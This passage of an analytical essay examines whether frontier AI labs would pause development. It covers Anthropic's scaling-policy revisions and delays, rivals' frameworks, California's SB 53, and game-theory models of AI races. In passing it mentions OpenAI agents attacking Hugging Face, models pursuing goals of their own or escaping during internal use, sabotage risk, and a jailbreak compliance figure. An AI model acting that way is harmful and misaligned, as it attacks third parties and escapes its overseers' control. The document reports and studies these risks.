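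So far investors have not clearly punished Anthropic for slowing down. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to the Associated Press, but that is poor evidence that investors approved. Tech Trenches notes that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes. But AI stocks fell after several lab leaders called for a broader slowdown in September, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

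*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, considered whether Anthropic's managers, customers, computing suppliers, public shareholders or trust could stop its next training run, and found that none could do so reliably. It pointed out that customers can reward a lab for visibly refusing to sell something dangerous, but not for deciding against training a model they never knew about. The essay also argued that competition and investors' expectations would prevent Anthropic from pausing alone. Its managers then delayed the next run anyway, which shows that the pressure was not absolute. But they chose to delay it, and nobody outside the company appears to have had the power to make them.

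### What the halt covers

A lab can stop one kind of work while the dangerous part continues elsewhere in the company. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, but Mynavi News reports that small-scale research and development continued. Labs also make models more capable after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released two new models on November 9, during the delay. The releases did not break Anthropic's promise, since the purpose of the delay was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model, but it would be misleading to say that Anthropic paused training.

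The company's new waiting period has a similar limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Security and safety research is exempt, but the boundary is hard to draw. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic draws this line itself and has not said that anyone will check what the new model was doing during the 14 days. An embedded evaluator could check this, and Amodei suggests that one could judge which research is exempt. The Tech Trenches post accepts that the pretraining delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

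OpenAI's rules also have a gap, because those with legal force are weakest for models used inside the company, where the July attack began. Its Preparedness Framework, the scaling policy it last updated in April 2025, applies to models that its own staff use. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it faces penalties under California law for breaking. But Not For Private Gain finds that this newer framework largely covers models deployed outside the company.

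Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the labs' slowdowns that summer were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He said companies still seemed to lack serious controls that would prevent such incidents. If a lab pauses for six weeks without changing anything, it will face the same danger when it resumes.

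### Whether one lab's halt lowers the overall risk

Even if one lab halts completely, the others can carry on. In the earlier example, five labs that each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding back had only a 59 percent chance of all doing so (0.9 to the fifth power). To raise that to 90 percent, each lab would need about a 98 percent chance of holding back.

Even 90 percent is hard for one lab to reach, because it has to notice the danger, have someone willing and able to order a halt, and stop the right work. If each step is equally likely to succeed once the earlier ones have, each needs about a 97 percent chance. OpenAI's record between May and July 2026 does not suggest a 97 percent chance of noticing the danger.

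The labs' choices are not really independent, though. They read the same news, compete for the same staff and answer to many of the same governments. Martin notes that within 24 hours of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him. Amodei describes a slower influence. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". The second example is his own account, and agreeing with an essay commits a rival to very little, but both examples suggest that labs sometimes move together.

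The result can change a good deal if the labs' decisions are linked. Suppose there is an 85 percent chance that a shared rule or scare makes all five labs hold back, and that otherwise each lab decides separately, with a one in three chance of holding back. Each lab still has a 90 percent chance of holding back overall, but the chance that all five do is about 85 percent, compared with 59 percent if they always decided independently.

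Race pressure pushes in the opposite direction, because the more labs stop, the more the remaining one may gain by continuing. Martin describes the companies as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In the worst case for these five labs, no two ever go ahead at the same time, so their 10 percent chances of going ahead add up to 50 percent, and all five hold back only half the time. So if each lab is 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance that all five do could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. If leaders are right that rivals would carry on without them, either the chance that all five hold back is near the bottom of that range or each lab's own chance is well below 90 percent.

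The calculation also treats all five labs as equally advanced, which may make the odds look worse than they are. At any given moment, only the labs that can build the dangerous model have to hold back. If two of the five can, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that both do is 81 percent. The other three can keep training for a while without creating the same danger. The leader's halt might also slow them down, since Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and a leader that stops should no longer add to that acceleration.

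But laggards catch up, so the longer a halt lasts, the more labs have to join it. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* finds an argument in Anthropic's scaling policy that if one lab pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections will take the lead. That argument is sound for a pause long enough for those developers to overtake. With a shorter pause, a leader can delay the danger and stay ahead.

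As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company would adopt embedded evaluators alone but considered the rest of pacing useless unless the whole industry took part. Five weeks after that filing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would adopt the 14-day wait by itself. The company evidently sees some value in acting alone, if only as an example to others and a first step toward the law it wants.

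How much time a halt must provide depends on how long safety work will take. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks even a fully united American industry would probably need an international agreement. He reads Amodei as assuming that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he grants that Amodei doesn't explicitly say so. If an extra year or two would bring most of the safety benefit, as Amodei suggested in September, a few American labs acting together might be able to provide much of that time.

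## Capability thresholds and the promise to pause

A lab's scaling policy is the natural place to say in advance what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous and its rivals keep going. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic originally promised to pause, with one narrow exception. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what its competitors are doing.

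### How a threshold rule works

Anthropic's version 2.2, from May 2025, shows the usual design. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out these steps:

1. The lab defines a dangerous ability. One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree, say, to make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.
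2. It tests its models for that ability. Anthropic ran a quick check first. It ran the full tests if a model showed a fourfold gain in "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, or if six months of later improvements had built up.
3. If the lab can't show that the model is well below the threshold, it acts as though the model has crossed it.
4. It applies stronger safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic required protections that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and enough security to keep non-state attackers from stealing the model.
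5. If the safeguards aren't ready, the lab holds the model back until they are.

The third step is important because it counts uncertainty against the lab. When METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a rule like this would have required the developer to assume the worst.

The fifth step was already less than a firm commitment to stop. If Anthropic found that a model needed stronger safeguards and it couldn't provide them at once, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", which could mean either stopping or using a temporary fix.

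### The original promise and its exception

The first version, Anthropic (2023), was blunter. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised in bold type to "pause the scaling" of Anthropic's models, or delay releasing new ones, whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. "Scaling" meant making models more capable by any means, whether more computing power or better algorithms.

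The promise therefore covered training as well as release. Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a powerful model from the risks of merely having one, such as theft or the model escaping during internal use. It promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded what its containment measures could handle. It expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

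Anthropic also explained in a footnote that it might relax its safeguards if society's defenses improved, but not because rivals had released risky models. It reasoned that another company's catastrophic risk did not make its own acceptable, and that thinking otherwise could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, described the company's protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable.

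Anthropic's promise to pause still had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through versions of the policy. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic widened the clause considerably in the second version, which took effect in October 2024. This version allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

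So the promise was conditional from the start, and after October 2024 an ordinary careless competitor was enough to release Anthropic from it. But the default still favored stopping. A promise to pause unless a rival goes ahead and a promise to pause only if every rival does both let a lab continue when it knows its rivals are continuing. When the lab doesn't know what its rivals are doing, only the first promise requires it to pause. AI labs know little about one another's unreleased models, so the default often matters.

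Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its third security level had to stop. Anthropic gave reasons for both changes, and neither is damning, but they show that it could rewrite a requirement before that requirement constrained it.

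A more awkward case arose in February 2026 over a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced in its public log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy and kept only a much higher one for automated research.

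Anthropic removed the lower threshold just as it was about to matter. The timing looks bad, but it is weak evidence that the company made the change to avoid crossing the threshold. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says staff were discussing something like version 3 as early as January 2025. The company also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which addressed some of the same issues.

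### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations say that a developer whose models reach a threshold should make a strong argument that those models won't cause a catastrophe. For the most advanced models, this would probably require security good enough to resist theft by states. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

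Anthropic argued that total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Futurism also quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

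Kaplan's second remark goes further than the policy, which still calls for a delay when Anthropic is well ahead. The 2023 footnote was meant to rule out the official reasoning, because it lets each lab treat the other labs' risk as a reason to accept its own.

Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the old promise. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists what it calls public goals rather than hard commitments, and issues a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover public models and some that only staff can use, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also committed to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund point out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even these unilateral commitments.

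### When Anthropic still promises to delay

The remaining promises are in an appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8. The appendix describes three scenarios. The last row of this table describes a situation the appendix omits.

| Position of Anthropic's rivals | What Anthropic promises | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
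| Clear evidence that none will soon have a "highly capable" model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or soon to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs | Anthropic judges their safeguards as best it can |
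| One rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No delay necessarily follows |
| At least one rival is close behind and can't show that it has contained the risk | No delay | Anthropic may still choose to pause |

The missing situation is the one the leaders describe when they say they can't stop. A single careless rival is enough to create it. If four competitors had excellent safeguards and a fifth did not, the second row wouldn't apply, because that row requires strong evidence about every competitor.

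The first promise lasts only as long as Anthropic has a "significant lead," a term it doesn't define. Pausing also shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and counts a lead of at least three months as significant. If it stands still while its rivals advance, it can delay for about six months before the obligation ends. With a four-month lead, it can delay for about one month. If it counts only a lead of a year or more as significant, being nine months ahead doesn't oblige it to delay at all. These numbers are invented, but any of these definitions would be consistent with the text.

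The standard of evidence also favors continuing. The duty begins only when Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close, but it ends as soon as the company stops believing that its lead is significant. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgment.

Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, a very high bar that a model doesn't meet just by helping people make biological weapons. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's models meet it only if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is accelerating dramatically, probably because AI is automating the research.

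The second test requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. At that speed, one year brings two years of progress, so if an ordinary year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The July revision also clarified that the test isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools are making research dramatically faster than it would be without them. Anthropic reasonably argues that a steady trend may well continue without accelerating. But AI could be doing much of the research before the promise to delay took effect.

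The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the danger its rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. This gives the trustees a more direct say than they have over ordinary training decisions. However, the board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and it only needs to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

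In April 2026, after readers asked for clarity, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. By version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. News reports that it had dropped its promise to pause were therefore broadly right, but some implied that it had ruled out pausing.

### The dispute over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it mainly by arguing that nobody can write good pause rules years in advance. A lab that commits too early, he says, may have to make sacrifices that help no one. In his example, security, the old policy seemed to require protection against theft by states once models became capable enough. He thinks Anthropic could achieve that in time only by halting, perhaps for years, or by doing something with much the same effect, and he doesn't think it should do either. He also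 says there is no "strong and broad political will" to slow AI as much as safety requires.

His other argument is that if declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a ruinous halt, the people who make the declaration have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. Williams and Freund accept that the old rules created this incentive. The problem is serious, and removing the required halt should make candid reports easier. But without that requirement, crossing a threshold no longer stops the company. If the company finds an unacceptable danger and explains in a Risk Report why it will proceed, the report is useful to outsiders, but the danger remains.

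Karnofsky hasn't ruled out a unilateral pause. He says he has a document describing circumstances that would call for one, but it is private, so it is little help to outsiders trying to forecast Anthropic's behavior. He is reluctant to turn it into a commitment because the right choice would depend on politics and on how convincing the evidence was to others. He also fears that a pause today would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

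Zvi Mowshowitz's main complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is about trust. He agrees that it was better to abandon the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but he thinks that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes cooperation harder between labs and with governments. He proposes that the company say it "intends" to do things rather than that it has "committed" to them.

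The dispute over what Anthropic promised is partly about what its employees told people. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, says staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. Evan Hubinger, who in September 2026 put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, once told a skeptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He now says he meant only that the policy stated clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas concedes that many employees, himself included, gave a much more "ironclad" impression than version 3 reflects, and that this showed poor judgment. Karnofsky seems to have been more cautious all along, but he didn't work at Anthropic when it made the original promise.

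The text partly supports both sides. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, which always had an escape clause. But the company also printed the commitment in bold and called it unilateral, so it should have expected people to take it as a commitment.

Mowshowitz also worries that "you should see the other guy" will become an excuse for almost any risk. Kaplan told TIME that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. Mowshowitz finds little comfort in this if the standard is the least responsible major rival, though he expects Anthropic to choose to behave better than that. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so seriously hurt the company. He also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too gradually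 for any single moment to set off an alarm.

Williams and Freund began with a negative view and ended with a cautiously positive one. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, though it believed it would then have lost its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and then invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and disclose more. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

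If informed observers already gave the old promise little chance of producing a pause, its abandonment should only slightly lower their forecast of the likelihood of restraint. Anyone who took the promise at face value should lower theirs much more.

Their approval is qualified, because they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that companies that copied its early policy will copy the retreat but not the added disclosure. They think Anthropic could have made unconditional promises that would have burdened it little, such as requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level. They also argued in March 2026 that a company that blames a lack of collective action should campaign harder for regulation. Amodei's later proposals for a law that could block dangerous models partly answer that criticism.

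### Other labs and California's law

Like Anthropic, OpenAI makes exceptions for rivals. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Strict safeguards remain the default, as they did under the escape clause Anthropic had from October 2024. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework.

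Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that it might not adopt the safeguards it described unless other companies adopted similar ones. In its own framework that year, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome if the company couldn't reduce the risk enough. Whether a model met that threshold could depend on Meta's rivals, because a danger that a rival's model had already created might not count as unique.

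California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives such documents some legal force. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine. The law doesn't specify when a lab must stop. Each developer writes its own thresholds and can revise them, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons.

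Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and it still describes its scaling policy as voluntary. If Anthropic failed to delay as the appendix on competitors requires, it would therefore not automatically break California law. SB 53 makes it riskier for a lab to ignore the framework it has filed, but it doesn't make a conditional pause unconditional.

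### Restraint when rivals carry on

In the earlier formula, *c* was the chance that every developer able to cause the catastrophe holds back when it needs to. If rivals are close behind and careless, Anthropic's written rules don't commit it to any delay, so they give little reason to put *c* high. If Anthropic is far ahead, the rules commit it to a delay that lasts until its lead is no longer significant. The commitment is strongest when every relevant competitor already has strong safeguards, but a leader who says that his rivals would carry on regardless doesn't expect that situation.

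Wider adoption of the same rules wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose five labs all copied Anthropic's appendix and were level with one another. None would have a lead that required it to delay, and each would have to match the others only once it had strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. The labs would be following their rules whether they all held back until it was safe or all raced ahead. The rules could help sustain a shared slowdown, but some lab would first have to slow down voluntarily, or a government would have to require it.

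The leaders seem to agree. When version 3.0 came out, Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Labs can still do more than their policies require, as Anthropic did when it later delayed pretraining. But if a leader's moderate estimate assumes that his own lab would hold back while careless rivals kept going, he is relying on the lab's future judgment, because its written promises don't cover that case.

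## Rivals and China in the leaders' own account of why they continue

Amodei and Hassabis have both said they would rather go more slowly, and both have explained why they don't. They spoke together in Davos on January 20, 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). In the World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript, Hassabis says a slightly slower pace might help society get this right, but "would require some coordination". Amodei says he wishes he had the five to ten years that Hassabis expects before AGI. When the moderator tells him he could just slow down, he replies that he can't, because geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach.

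He didn't think Google was the obstacle. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

Amodei was gloomier in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from later that month. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He saw room only for "a slight moderation". Denying chips to autocracies would hold them back for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully, with a common legal framework to restrain their own companies.

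On May 14, Anthropic set out its position on China in *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models, and in the other they are only a few months ahead. Anthropic argues that a close contest would push companies in both countries to release models faster with weaker checks, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. It therefore wants a large lead partly for safety. It also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good.

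Three weeks later, Anthropic discussed labs rather than countries in *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to June 4. The company says that an effective slowdown would probably be a good thing, and it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change which company was in front without starting the wider deliberation that Anthropic thinks is missing.

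By the autumn, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down, but in November he still called stopping both infeasible and undesirable. The change is consistent with his earlier position, since he had allowed in his January essay that better evidence of imminent danger might justify much stronger action, and by September he thought the summer's events had provided that evidence. The reasons he gave in November all concern whether a pause is desirable, so his case that it is infeasible rests on the January argument about rivals.

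### Three claims inside the race argument

These statements combine a prediction that rivals will continue, a claim that things would be worse without a careful lab, and a value judgment that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

The prediction that rivals would carry on most undermines an estimate that counts on pausing, because it directly lowers *c*, the chance that everyone able to cause a catastrophe holds back. How much it does so depends on whether rivals would carry on only if one lab stopped alone, in which case they might still stop together, or would carry on whatever anyone offered them. Hassabis's remarks at Davos go no further than the first, weaker version. Amodei also seems to hold the weaker version about labs in democracies, but in January he came close to the stronger one about authoritarian states,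 writing that he didn't see "how we could possibly convince them to stop". He can consistently expect Western labs to coordinate, but he had little basis then for counting on China to join them. By September he had softened slightly, proposing that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

The comparison is compatible with any estimate of catastrophe, for the same reason that Anthropic's "calculated bet" is. If it is true, it gives a careful lab a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't weaken the case for a joint slowdown.

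Anthropic's evidence for the comparison is mostly about China. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. However, Anthropic estimates that Chinese labs are at least several months behind, so if it stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead. The comparison would then depend on how much more careful Anthropic is than those two companies, which the Chinese figures don't measure.

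The value judgment limits how long a leader would be willing to pause, even though it isn't a forecast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Someone who believes this will accept a pause only while democracies stay safely ahead.

It can also reduce the benefit of a pause. Suppose that slowing down cuts the chance of losing control of AI from 20 to 8 percent, but raises the chance of permanent authoritarian domination from 5 to 12 percent. These figures are invented, and the two outcomes don't overlap. For someone who counts both as catastrophes, slowing down cuts the total risk by 5 points, from 25 to 20 percent. For someone who counts only loss of control, it cuts the risk by 12 points. Believing that nobody will pause therefore raises the first person's estimate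 by less. Amodei accepts that there is a trade-off, and writes that building AI carefully "is in genuine tension with the need for democratic nations to stay ahead".

Believing that democracies should lead doesn't commit him to racing as fast as possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others do, and concludes that a racing country should avoid slowing its own development and try to slow its competitors. Anthropic's support for chip controls fits the second priority, but its support for regulation and pacing goes against the first.

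### Which game the labs are playing

Labs might keep racing for two different reasons. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. In an assurance game, each lab would slow down if it were sure the other would too, and it races only because it isn't sure. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and Lab A's comes first.

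| What the labs do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A slows down, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races, B slows down | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The columns differ only in whether a lab would rather overtake a rival that has slowed down or slow down alongside it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lab A gains a point by racing whatever Lab B does, so a promise from Lab B gives it no reason to slow down. That would take a change in the payoffs, such as a legal penalty. In the assurance game, Lab A should slow down if it thinks Lab B is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. That threshold rises as the payoff for slowing down alone gets worse. If that payoff falls from 0 to −4, perhaps because Lab B answers to a hostile government, Lab A has to be more than 83 percent sure.

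The leaders mostly describe an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at Davos in which Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that and thought it would be better for the world. Anthropic's June offer to pause if others verifiably do has the same structure. Altman and Musk, who backed Amodei's call for pacing in September, were also endorsing a shared slowdown, though their endorsements don't show what either would do if the others refused.

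But in June Anthropic also called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. That is the incentive in a prisoner's dilemma. Both descriptions could be accurate if Anthropic would honor a joint pause but fears that some rival wouldn't. One such rival is enough to prevent a joint pause, because it will race and the others will then prefer to race too.

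The leaders' words are also weak evidence of their preferences. A lab that intended to cheat would still offer to stop if everyone else did, since it risks nothing by offering while nobody can check. Gary Marcus made roughly this accusation after the June report. Outlook Business quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants people to discuss an option that it doesn't "actually plan to take". In the same article, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, complained that the company issues dire warnings and then races ahead. Sacks's charge has less force against a lab in an assurance game, which would race for as long as it distrusted its rivals, even if its warnings were sincere. Marcus's charge is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic did promise to help build systems for verifying a pause, which would remove its excuse for racing if they worked. Those systems may be a long way off, as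 the Council on Foreign Relations calls the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a race can begin as one game and turn into the other. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they can't restart. The danger depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm deciding whether to continue compares the growth in its future profits with the chance of disaster. If another month of development would raise those profits by 5 percent with its rival standing still, it continues as long as the chance of disaster that month is below 5 percent. While the danger is low, it continues whatever its rival does. Once the danger is high enough, it stops if and only if its rival stops.

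A firm like this would accept a 4 percent monthly risk of extinction for 5 percent more profit, but a leader who also cared about everyone else's lives would stop sooner.

The outcome at the dangerous stage depends on how quickly each firm can see the other stop and how far each trusts the other to be rational. If both firms see everything immediately and each knows the other is rational, they stop no later than the point where the two rates are equal. Either firm can stop there, knowing that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. Both may race until disaster if detection is slow, or if each suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing to disaster is the only stable outcome when trust is low, but that immediate stopping is also possible when trust is moderate. In that case, faster detection can backfire at first, because each firm is tempted to wait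 until it has seen the other stop.

This fits the distinction Amodei drew at Davos. He can talk to Hassabis and evidently trusts him, but he neither trusts the Chinese government nor knows how to check its compliance. He can therefore consistently be hopeful about an agreement with Hassabis and pessimistic about one with China. The model understates the danger in one way, because it assumes that AI models already built pose no further danger once development stops.

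*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the harsher conclusion that when the winner gains a sizable advantage and a catastrophe would hit everyone, players race however large the catastrophe is. One possible explanation is that a lab that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway will suffer it whether or not it slows down, so the disaster doesn't affect its decision. If this describes AI, Pichai's hope that people will rally as the danger grows is misplaced, because a greater danger would not slow anyone down.

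### How a race erodes safety

A race can raise the risk even if every team wants to avoid disaster. The best-known model of how comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It works like this:

1. Each of *n* teams has some level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
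3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

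In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, and it wins one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

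Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows its own capability and where everyone knows everyone's. Putting μ = 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
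| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does more information, because teams that discover they are close together cut corners to get ahead.

There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and they are less likely to win against more competitors. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

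When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.3 gives a 30 percent chance that the AI works safely. Doubling the lead raises that chance to 60 percent, and Anthropic makes essentially this argument for wanting to be 12 to 24 months ahead of China. But halving the enmity has the same effect. The conviction that authoritarian states must not win amounts to a high *e*, so a leader who holds it takes more risks at any given lead.

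The model is very simple, and later work has questioned several of its assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the developers who ignore safety. It also has them advance faster over many rounds, so it matters how far away the goal is. Fudenberg and Koh object that nobody in a one-shot race can watch a rival and respond, which leaves out how labs might agree to slow down.

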